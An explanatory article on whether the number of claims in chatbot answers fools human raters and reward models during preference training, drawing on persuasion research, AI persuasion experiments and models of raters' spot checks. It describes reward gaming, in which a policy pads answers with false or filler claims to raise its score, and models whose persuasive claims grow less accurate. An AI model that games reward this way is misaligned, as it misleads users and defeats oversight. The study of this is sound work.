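# Whether the number of claims in an answer fools human raters and reward models

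## What claim volume is and where it enters preference training

Claim volume is the number of separate checkable statements in an answer, whether true or false. Once a chatbot can produce fluent text, developers have people or other models compare pairs of its answers, then train it to produce the kind of answer that wins. If answers with more claims win more often, the chatbot learns to make more claims. Whether it also learns to make more true and useful claims depends on why those answers won.

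This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers also train models to imitate example answers and use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code. Developers use preferences for everything a program can't mark, which includes most requests for an explanation. Models now make many of the comparisons between answers, but the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

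### From a choice to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern for preference training. First, the company trained a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it replied to questions instead of continuing the text. Human raters then compared answers to about 33,000 prompts (questions and instructions) and said which were better. OpenAI used these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the first model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

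A rater's choice carries very little information. Some early projects let raters mark how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, but used only which answer won to train the reward model. Lambert points out that the winner is often just the better of the two answers shown, and that both may be wrong.

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

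The left side is the probability that a rater who sees answers A and B picks A. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers to the same question. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to maximize the probability of the choices raters made.

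The formula can also estimate the score gap from raters' choices. If raters pick a 20-claim answer over a 5-claim answer 70% of the time, the estimated gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The estimate is the same whether they learned more from the 20-claim answer or merely found it impressive.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the formula as a model of a noisy rater, someone who has a real preference but sometimes answers against it. This noise averages out over thousands of choices, but when most raters share a mistake, more data only reinforces it in the reward model.

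The last step trains the model, called the policy, to produce answers with a high average score. A penalty, scaled by a setting called beta, keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. The score covers the whole answer, so if an answer with 20 claims scores high and two of them are false, training has no separate signal to identify those two.

Claim volume can therefore affect preference training at several points. Raters may favour answers with more claims, perhaps because nobody has time to check every claim. The reward model may learn this preference from the raters' choices, or exaggerate it, since the number of claims is easier to learn than whether they are true. The policy may then learn that adding claims is an easy way to raise its reward. An AI judge, a general language model that replaces the rater, may have its own bias towards answers with more claims.

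### One question, two answers

Take the question "Why is the Eiffel Tower taller in summer?" Answer A makes five claims:

> The tower is wrought iron (1), and iron expands as it warms (2). Summer sun and warm air heat the metal (3), so the tower is roughly ten to fifteen centimetres taller on a hot summer day than on a freezing winter one (4). It shrinks again as the metal cools (5).

Answer B opens with the same five claims and carries on:

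> The sunlit side expands more than the shaded side (6), which tilts the top slightly away from the sun (7). Iron expands more than aluminium does (8). Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower (9), starting in 1887 (10), for the 1889 World's Fair (11). The fair marked the centenary of the French Revolution (12). The tower stands on the Champ de Mars (13), weighs about 50,000 tonnes (14), contains about 2.5 million rivets (15), and has three levels open to visitors (16). It was the tallest structure in the world (17) until the Chrysler Building passed it in 1930 (18). Painters recoat it about every seven years (19), and several million people visit it each year (20).

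Two of B's claims are false, because aluminium expands about twice as much as iron and the tower weighs roughly 10,000 tonnes. Claims 6 and 7 are true and add to the explanation. The other eleven additions are filler claims, which are true but don't help answer the question. Suppose also that A links to one source and B to four, all about the tower's history.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
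| Length in words | about 50 | about 150 |
| Claim volume | 5 | 20 |
| Citations | 1 | 4 |
| True claims | 5 | 18 |
| Precision | 100% | 90% |
| True claims that help to answer | 5 | 7 |

These quantities tend to rise together, which is why people confuse them, but each can change independently. Adding a greeting, a restatement of the question and an offer of further help would lengthen A to 150 words without adding a claim. Cutting B down to a terse list would shorten it but keep all 20 claims. Adding six more links would change only the citation count in the table, because a citation just points to a source, which may or may not support the sentence before it.

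Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, write it as S/T, where T is the number of claims and S the number of supported ones. They call S the "detail level". A model can get perfect precision by making one safe claim, so evaluators pair precision with recall, which measures how much the answer covers. In Amatya and colleagues' version, recall is S divided by a target number K, capped at 1. With a target of 10, A gets 0.5 and B gets 1, even though only seven of B's claims are relevant to the question.

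Other evaluators compare the answer with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds a claim-to-fact ratio, the number of claims divided by the number of facts on the list. If the list for the tower had seven facts, matching claims 1 to 7, A would cover five of them at a ratio of 0.7, and B would cover all seven at a ratio of 2.9. The higher ratio is a useful warning that B used many more claims to cover two more facts.

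None of these counts gives more weight to the claims that matter most. Suppose both answers got claim 2 wrong and stated that iron shrinks as it warms. Neither explanation would work, yet A's precision would fall to 80% and B's only to 85%. The longer answer would look more reliable even though it was just as wrong about what the reader asked. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that in model answers whose key information was false, precision was low over the first few claims and rose as the answer went on.

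### The arithmetic of errors

If each claim is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains 0.1 × n errors on average and is entirely true with probability 0.9^n.

| Claims | Expected errors | Chance that every claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 20 | 2 | 12% |

The model's per-claim accuracy is the same in both rows. A reader who wants an answer with no mistakes should still strongly prefer the first.

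Better models make errors at a lower rate, but they also write answers with far more than 20 claims. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current systems, each a model combined with the software that runs it and supplies its tools, on 230 real financial questions. The average answer contained between 28 and 127 claims, depending on the system. A claim counted as hallucinated if nothing in the system's own research record supported it and outside evidence contradicted it, so errors that a system copied from a bad source were left out. The systems hallucinated between 0.03% and 2.38% of their claims, and between 0.9% and 47% of their answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

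Two systems in *AgenticFinBench* nearly isolate the effect of claim volume. Both used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but in different software, and their error rates per claim were almost identical, at 0.61% and 0.62%. The first averaged 82 claims per answer and hallucinated in 31% of its answers, while the second averaged 127 claims and hallucinated in 42%.

Real errors are not independent, though. Dependence does not change the expected number of errors, so 20 claims at 90% accuracy still contain two errors on average, but it changes how the errors are distributed across answers. In the extreme case, a model gets every claim in an answer right or every claim wrong, so nine in ten of its 20-claim answers are flawless and the rest are entirely wrong. The DeepSeek system with 127 claims per answer is a milder case. If its errors occurred independently at the same rate, about 55% of answers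 of that length would contain at least one hallucination, but *AgenticFinBench* recorded 42%. The difference arises partly because answers vary in length and partly because errors cluster on hard questions. In each of the 18 systems, the worst tenth of the questions held between 38% and 93% of all the claims that the checkers could not confirm.

Errors also tend to cluster within an answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in consecutive claims in biographies by GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model when it was released in 2024. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied open models of several sizes. An unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest one in that comparison. A long answer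 would still probably contain an error. In the 20-claim example, with the overall error rate still at 10%, either the 0.1 correlation or the 1.71 ratio raises the chance of a flawless answer only from 12% to about 14% or 15%.

A bigger problem for long answers is that the error rate rises as they go on. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. They attribute the drop to the model running out of facts it knows well. They also tested whether early mistakes lead to later ones by planting a false statement in the opening sentence, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. Chakrabarti instead blames the model's commitment to its own wrong guesses, but also finds more errors towards the end of an answer than at the start. On either account, the twentieth claim is less likely to be true than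 the fifth. If the first five claims are true with probability 0.9 and the next fifteen with probability 0.85, the expected number of errors is 2.75, compared with 2 if all twenty had probability 0.9, and the chance of a flawless answer falls to about 5%.

### The test for being fooled

A rater may be right to prefer answer B, because it offers two more useful facts than A. Even a rater who can't check any of the claims has some reason to prefer it. If nine claims in ten are usually true, an answer with 20 claims contains 18 true ones on average, compared with 4.5 for an answer with 5 claims.

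Whether extra claims are worth having depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a true and useful claim benefits the reader by v and a false one harms them by c. At 90% reliability, one more claim on the subject is worth 0.9v − 0.1c on average, which is positive as long as c is less than 9v. That may well hold for a question about a tower, but it is hard to believe for a question about a drug dose. Filler doesn't benefit the reader even when it is true, so v is zero and any harm from errors makes the extra claim a net loss.

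It can be sensible for raters and reward models to prefer answers with more information. But claim volume fools them when adding a false or irrelevant claim raises the score about as much as adding a true and useful one.

The gain from adding a claim k to an answer y is the change in the answer's score, gain(k) = r(y + k) − r(y). Human raters choose between answers instead of scoring them, but the Bradley-Terry formula converts their choices into score gaps, so the same test works for them. A judge who isn't fooled gives a positive gain to a true and useful claim, roughly none to filler, and a negative gain to a falsehood. A completely fooled judge gives all three the same positive gain. Most real cases probably lie in between, and the ratio of the gain from a false claim to the gain from a true and useful one shows how close the judge is to being completely fooled. If a false claim adds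 0.3 points and a true and useful one adds 0.4, the false claim earns three quarters of the reward that the true one does.

The comparison has to change whether a claim is true and keep everything else the same. In claim 8 of answer B, changing "more" to "less" makes the claim true without changing the answer's length, tone, topic or number of citations. If the score stays the same, the judge rewarded the answer for including the claim, regardless of whether it was true. Comparing A with B can't show this because B is longer, better cited and more informative as well as less accurate.

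*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature of an answer as spurious if the answer's real quality does not depend on it once every other relevant feature is fixed. If the number of true and useful claims is fixed, any further claims can only be filler or false. They can't improve the answer, so a score that keeps rising as they are added is following a spurious feature. In ordinary preference data, the number of useful claims usually grows with the total. The paper points out that such data may fail to separate a spurious feature from a relevant one, however many comparisons it contains. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to add false and irrelevant claims on purpose.

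## What persuasion experiments found about the number of arguments

In the early 1980s, the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran a similar experiment with printed messages instead of chatbot answers. They gave some readers a longer list of weak arguments and measured whether those readers agreed with the message more. An argument is a reason for accepting a conclusion, and it can contain several claims. The weak arguments were unconvincing rather than false, so the results show whether quantity can make up for poor quality, but they are only indirect evidence about whether it can make up for falsehood.

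### The senior exam experiment

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo published an experiment in which 168 university students read a message in favour of a new exam that students would take before graduating. Some read three arguments and others nine, and the arguments were either all strong or all weak. Petty and Cacioppo told some students that the exam would start the following year and others that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. Psychologists call a reader's personal stake in an issue "involvement".

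Each student saw one of the eight combinations, so about 21 students saw each. According to a Japanese account of the study, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), Petty and Cacioppo chose the arguments in a pilot test and matched the strong and weak ones on other qualities, such as how hard they were to understand. After reading, the students rated the exam on four nine-point scales (good or bad, beneficial or harmful, wise or foolish, favourable or unfavourable) and listed their thoughts.

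| Exam starts | Arguments | Effect of nine arguments compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| In ten years | Strong | More agreement |
| In ten years | Weak | More agreement |
| Next year | Strong | More agreement |
| Next year | Weak | Less agreement |

Students with little at stake were swayed by the number of arguments but not by their quality. Six extra weak arguments increased the message's persuasiveness about as much as six extra strong ones, as we would expect from a judge completely fooled by number. For students who might have to take the exam themselves, extra strong arguments helped the message and extra weak ones hurt it, so the number of arguments had no overall effect.

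The result for the high-stakes students is less impressive than it looks because of how Petty and Cacioppo defined quality. They called a message strong if readers who were trying to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if those thoughts were mostly unfavourable. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) repeats the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's objection that if careful readers failed to prefer the strong message, everyone would assume the researchers had picked the wrong arguments, and nobody would count it as evidence against the theory. The result for the low-stakes students is harder to dismiss, because the definition doesn't guarantee that inattentive readers will reward quantity. Still, a "strong" argument in this sense can be false, as with an invented statistic that readers find convincing.

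### Two routes and a rule of thumb

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) explains the difference between the two groups by proposing two routes to persuasion. On the central route, readers work through the arguments, compare them with what they already know, and change their minds according to the thoughts they have while doing so. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue that takes little effort to use, such as an expert's name or the number of arguments. An earlier experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had found the same pattern with expertise. Argument quality mattered most when the topic affected readers personally, and the speaker's expertise mattered most when it did not.

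The number of arguments can persuade by either route. Six more good arguments give a careful reader more to agree with, while someone skimming may notice only that the list is long. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists 20 reasons to buy the brand. If the reasons concern health, a smoker over fifty may weigh them one by one. A teenager who doesn't smoke may briefly like the brand more just because the list is long.

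The central route requires both motivation and ability. A reader who badly wants to get the answer right but can't evaluate the arguments may still have to use shortcuts.

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory at about the same time. Her paper *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980) describes these shortcuts as simple rules that people learn from experience, such as "statements by experts can usually be considered veridical". In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (1985), Wood, Kallgren and Priesler credit Chaiken's 1982 work with extending the idea to a message's surface features, and describe the rule that "length implies strength". People may learn this rule because the strong messages they have seen tended to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones. Wood and colleagues cite the senior exam experiment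 as evidence for it.

The rule is often right, but it fails when a writer adds length without adding strength, because the reader gives credit for the length anyway. The rule also doesn't distinguish length from the number of arguments. Nine arguments normally take more space than three, so a reader who follows it could be responding to either.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the idea of two routes and argue that cues and arguments are both evidence from which a person draws a conclusion. On their view, "this message gives nine reasons" is evidence that even a careful reader might use. The two-route theory predicts that people will rely less on quantity the more effort they put into judging the arguments. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, the effect of extra effort should depend more on what other evidence the reader has and how relevant it seems.

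### Experiments in which more arguments did not help

Chaiken had found almost the opposite pattern in her own 1980 experiment. Students read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to three terms a year. The administrator gave two or six arguments and either praised or insulted undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others a different one.

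The students who expected to discuss the topic found six arguments more persuasive than two, and the administrator's likeability made no difference. The other students agreed more with the likeable administrator, and the number of arguments made no difference.

The attentive students' result is easy to reconcile with the senior exam experiment. Chaiken drew the two-argument versions at random from the same pool of six, so the longer message offered more arguments of similar quality. If those arguments were reasonably good, careful readers should have found six more persuasive than two. It is harder to explain why the number of arguments didn't sway the inattentive students. They may have relied on the administrator's friendliness or rudeness as an easier cue, or six arguments may not have seemed like many.

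In 1987, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared nine arguments with three. The experimenters gave one group of students a personal stake by letting them vote on questions for their own final exam. These students felt more involved, but the number of arguments had no significant effect on any measure, overall or in combination with involvement. The proposed explanation is that mentioning a final exam made everyone read carefully. The arguments were also only of moderate quality, so careful readers had little reason to change their opinions much in either direction as the number rose. The result is therefore only weak evidence against Petty and Cacioppo, but it suggests that their effect disappears easily.

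A 1996 experiment used the senior exam topic again, this time with strong and weak arguments in the same message. Both two-route theories predict that weak arguments can reduce the effect of strong ones on highly involved readers, but the few earlier tests had conflicting results. The 1996 experiment varied the number of strong arguments, the number of weak arguments and the reader's involvement separately, and found clear evidence that weak arguments reduced attitude change. The thoughts readers listed suggested that they had combined favourable and unfavourable reactions into one overall judgement. Messages that mix strong and weak arguments are closer to chatbot answers, which usually contain some claims that help and some that don't.

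### Adding and averaging

Whether adding weak arguments makes a message more persuasive depends partly on how readers combine the arguments. Suppose a reader values each argument from 0 (worthless) to 10 (decisive). A short message has three arguments worth 8 each. A long one has the same three, plus six more worth 2 each.

| | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arguments | 3 | 9 |
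| Sum of their values | 24 | 36 |
| Average value | 8 | 4 |

A reader who adds up the values of the arguments prefers the long message, because any argument with some value raises the sum. One who averages them prefers the short message, since an extra argument raises the average only if it is better than the average so far.

Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz described the presenter's paradox in 2012. People who put together an offer tend to think that every good extra makes it better, while people who judge the offer tend to average the value of its parts. In one of their examples, people were willing to pay less for a music player with a case and a free song download than for the player and case alone.

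Pure averaging can't explain why nine strong arguments beat three in the senior exam experiment, since nine arguments worth 8 have the same average as three. One fix is to include the reader's starting opinion in the average:

judgement = (w × s + sum of the argument values) / (w + n)

Here, s is the starting opinion, n is the number of arguments, and w is the weight of the starting opinion, measured in arguments. With s = 0 and w = 3, three strong arguments give 24/6 = 4. Extra strong arguments now help, since nine give 72/12 = 6. Padding still hurts, because the padded message gives only 36/12 = 3.

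The 1996 result fits averaging but doesn't prove it. Petty and Cacioppo define weak arguments as ones that provoke mostly unfavourable thoughts, so readers may well give them negative values. If each of the six extra arguments were worth −1, the sum would fall from 24 to 18, and a reader who adds the values would also prefer the short message. Slightly good extras, like the free song, provide a better test because they raise the sum but lower the average.

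Many filler claims, such as the date when construction of the Eiffel Tower began, have only slight value. A rater who adds up the value of each claim might give the answer a little credit for the date, while a rater who averages those values would mark the answer down.

### Chatbots that argue with more claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, on topics drawn from 707 political issues. The model tried to move participants towards an assigned position, and they rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

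Language models and professional fact-checkers counted and checked 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. The study calls the number of claims in a conversation its "information density", though this number is not adjusted for length.

Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, and others were to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most successful was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

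The instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because each comparison covers only eight instructions.

The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3, added 1.15 claims per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

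However, the extra claims probably explain only a small part of that gain. At 0.3 points per claim, 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the improvement. Either the reward model mostly selected for something other than the number of claims, or the claims in the replies it selected were unusually persuasive.

Accuracy also fell when the researchers told the most persuasive models to use facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction and fewer than 10 under the others, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, and estimated their effect using conversations held back from the selection. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are the number of claims multiplied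 by the accurate and inaccurate shares.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.8 |

A smaller share of the claims was accurate in the most persuasive conditions, but people also heard more than three times as many accurate claims, so some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons. The totals don't separate the persuasive effect of the eleven extra true claims from that of the six extra false ones.

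### Whether the claims do the persuading

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we can tell that the instruction to use facts caused both more claims and more persuasion. That doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the instruction may also have made the replies longer, more specific or more relevant.

In one part of the study, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary instruction to use facts. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The researchers took this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasive methods and does not itself persuade. But the test was weak, because the fabrication instruction added only one inaccurate claim in every 40.

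They also looked at all their conditions together and found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number. A simple version of that analysis is:

persuasion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

If the total number of claims stays fixed, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so c is the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one. If c is zero, a false claim persuades neither more nor less than a true one, as it would with a completely fooled judge, which suggests that readers don't filter out errors.

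A follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, changed how much the AI could write. It compared current models with human persuaders on ten UK policy questions, again in text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

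The researchers then used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach 43 of them, and limited another version of the AI to roughly the length and speed of a human's writing. This constrained AI no longer had any advantage over the coached debaters. The words per conversation and claims per 100 words in the table, and the debaters' number of claims, are calculated from the other averages.

| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
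|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Messages per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words per conversation | about 1,900 | about 350 | about 280 |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 4.6 |
| Claims per 100 words | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Persuasion compared with unconstrained AI, in points | – | −4.2 | −4.1 |

The constraint made the AI's messages contain more claims per 100 words, yet they persuaded less, so claim density doesn't explain the AI's advantage. The total number of claims is a more likely explanation, but length and speed changed at the same time.

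The number of claims alone does not easily explain the comparison between the constrained AI and the coached debaters. The AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. The two wrote similar amounts, which is consistent with length mattering more. But when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues included the numbers of words and claims in the same statistical model, persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims. The average number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, which again suggests that inaccurate claims helped.

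Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 54%, or about 1.6 claims, and their persuasiveness by a statistically insignificant 1.0 points. At the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim, 1.6 more claims should add only about half a point, well within the experiment's margin of error. At that rate, the constrained AI, which made 25 fewer claims, should have lost 7.5 points. It lost 4.2, so each additional claim probably adds less as the number of claims grows.

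Even if making more claims does persuade people, the reason could be harmless. Each claim might give people a little more information, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. But people might also take the number of claims itself as a sign of a strong case, a heuristic known as "length implies strength". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

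Petty and Cacioppo predict that opinions formed through shortcuts will fade faster than opinions formed by thinking through the arguments. If people had mainly been impressed by the AI's long lists but had weighed the humans' arguments more carefully, the AI should have kept a smaller share of its effect. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share as the humans did, though the remaining effects are too small to support a firm conclusion.

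None of these experiments varied whether the claims were true while keeping everything else the same. The fabricated-information test came closest, but it barely changed the share of claims that were false.

### How a rater differs from a reader being persuaded

In all these experiments, someone tried to change people's minds about an issue, and researchers measured people's opinions of that issue. Raters instead judge the answers themselves. They can choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, even if they don't believe anything new after reading it, or choose an answer whose conclusion they reject.

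Raters also see two answers side by side, which makes the difference in quantity obvious. If the longer answer contains everything in the shorter one, its extra claims can look like a bonus. The buyers in the presenter's paradox priced one package at a time, so raters may be less inclined to average than those buyers were. But a comparison can also expose errors. If one answer states that aluminium expands more than iron and the other states the opposite, the rater knows that at least one is wrong, a warning that a person talking to a single persuasive chatbot doesn't get.

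The conversations in the AI experiments probably also changed opinions more than a written answer would. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about 3 points less than a conversation with the same model did. Raters often judge a single written answer, so we can't assume that the estimate of 0.3 points per claim applies to their choices.

It is unclear whether raters are likely to be more careful than the people in these experiments. Chaiken expects people to think harder when their judgement has consequences for themselves or others, and gives jurors as an example. A rater's choice affects the people who will use the chatbot, but it is one choice among thousands, and the rater never meets them. Even a conscientious rater may lack the time or knowledge to check the claims, and Petty and Cacioppo expect motivated people to use shortcuts in that situation.

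The persuasion experiments included one measure similar to a rater's judgement. After each conversation, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate the AI on scales from 0 to 100. Constraining the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how understood people felt and how enjoyable the AI was to talk to fell by only 6 or 7 points. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. When people were asked whether the AI had "lied or made things up", their answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

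## How many claims a rater can check

In 2022, Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward answers that were both helpful and honest. But it did not expect them to do much fact-checking, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The raters often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, which anyone could have discovered by trying the links.

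Most false claims are harder to catch than a dead link, and a rater has to check each claim separately. The number of errors that can go unnoticed in a long answer therefore depends on how many claims raters check.

### What developers tell raters about facts

Raters have to do more under some later guidelines. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes sets of human comparisons for training reward models, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for one of them. Raters should give most weight to whether an answer follows the prompt's instructions, then to its correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. They "should search the internet when they are unsure about correctness". But a rater who finds a false claim plausible isn't unsure about it. Many people would accept, without looking it up, the false claim that iron expands more than aluminium.

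The same guidelines give raters a reason to favour answers with more claims. An incomplete answer counts as less correct than a complete one, while irrelevant extra information counts against clarity, which is the lowest priority.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encouraged the more than 6,400 raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the next dataset in the series, to check claims by searching the web, but banned them from using language models. Raters had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, enough to mention one error but not to report on 20 claims.

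Other raters were told to check little or nothing. Google told some raters of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to rely on what they knew or a "quick web search", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. It also told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In an experiment for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers told raters not to consult outside sources when comparing answers about 266 common misconceptions.

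### How long checking takes

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired professional annotators in Japan to check claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading social media posts. The researchers had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim. The annotators read the pages in order until they could decide, then recorded a verdict, the passage that settled it, and how important the claim was to the question. This took about three minutes per claim.

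The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking both answers in a comparison would take one person about 68 minutes and cost about $57. Even then, 29% of the claims could not be confirmed or refuted from the pages.

Raters usually have much less time. Popular Science, citing Bloomberg, reported a three-minute limit for some Bard tasks, and Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes per answer in a 2024 experiment. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian passage in which a Gemini rater said her limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Reading two responses for a comparison would take her four minutes at 250 words a minute. The remaining eleven minutes would allow three or four checks at the Japanese annotators' pace, or about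 two per answer.

Paying raters by the task can also discourage checking, because they earn less per hour the more claims they look up. Anthropic found it easier to get high-quality work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. But workers on Mechanical Turk were faster and produced about 80% of the data.

Advertised hourly rates are now fairly high. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50, though this covers all kinds of AI-training work, including specialist jobs. At that rate, the 68-minute check would still cost a developer about as much as it cost Niwa and colleagues.

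### A model of spot checks

A simple model illustrates what happens when raters check only a few claims. Suppose an answer contains n claims, of which m are false, and a rater picks k of them at random and judges each one correctly. Then

P(no error found) = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top counts the selections that contain only true claims, and the bottom counts all possible selections. With one false claim in five and two checks, six of the ten possible pairs contain only true claims, so the answer passes 60% of the time.

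| Answer | Claims checked | Chance of finding no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, 1 false | 2 | 60% |
| 20 claims, 4 false | 2 | 63% |
| 20 claims, 4 false | 8 | 10% |
| 20 claims, 1 false | 2 | 90% |

The 20-claim answer has four false claims and the five-claim answer has one, but a rater who checks two claims is no more likely to find an error in the longer answer. When the number of checks is fixed, the chance of finding an error depends on the share of claims that are false and hardly at all on the total number of claims. A rater who checked 40% of the claims in both answers would find no error in the longer one only 10% of the time, but that takes eight checks, or about 24 minutes at three minutes each.

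Adding 15 filler claims to the five-claim answer (last row) cut the rater's chance of finding the error from 40% to 10%.

False claims can raise the score of a long answer. Suppose each claim the rater doesn't check adds 0.3 points, and each falsehood the rater discovers subtracts 1 point. If the rater checks two of five claims, any particular claim has a 40% chance of being checked, so a false claim changes the score by 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.22 on average. If the rater checks two of 20 claims, the chance is 10%, and a false claim changes the score by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 on average. With two checks and these invented numbers, a false claim raises the average score when the answer has nine or more claims.

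Real raters don't pick claims at random, and they can do better than random checking by starting with the claims that matter most. Only a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' answers directly addressed the question, so two random checks would usually include none of those claims. But raters who check the opening and skim the rest will probably do worse than random checking, because errors are more common later in an answer.

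Longer answers have a higher error rate, which makes their errors only a little easier to find. At the error rates that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o's biographies, a rater who checked two random claims would find an error about 11% of the time in a 100-word biography and 18% of the time in a 500-word one. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the word count, the longer biography would contain more than eight times as many errors.

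Raters also make mistakes when they do check. If they recognize only three quarters of the false claims they look at, the answer with four errors in 20 claims passes 72% of the time after two checks and 22% after eight.

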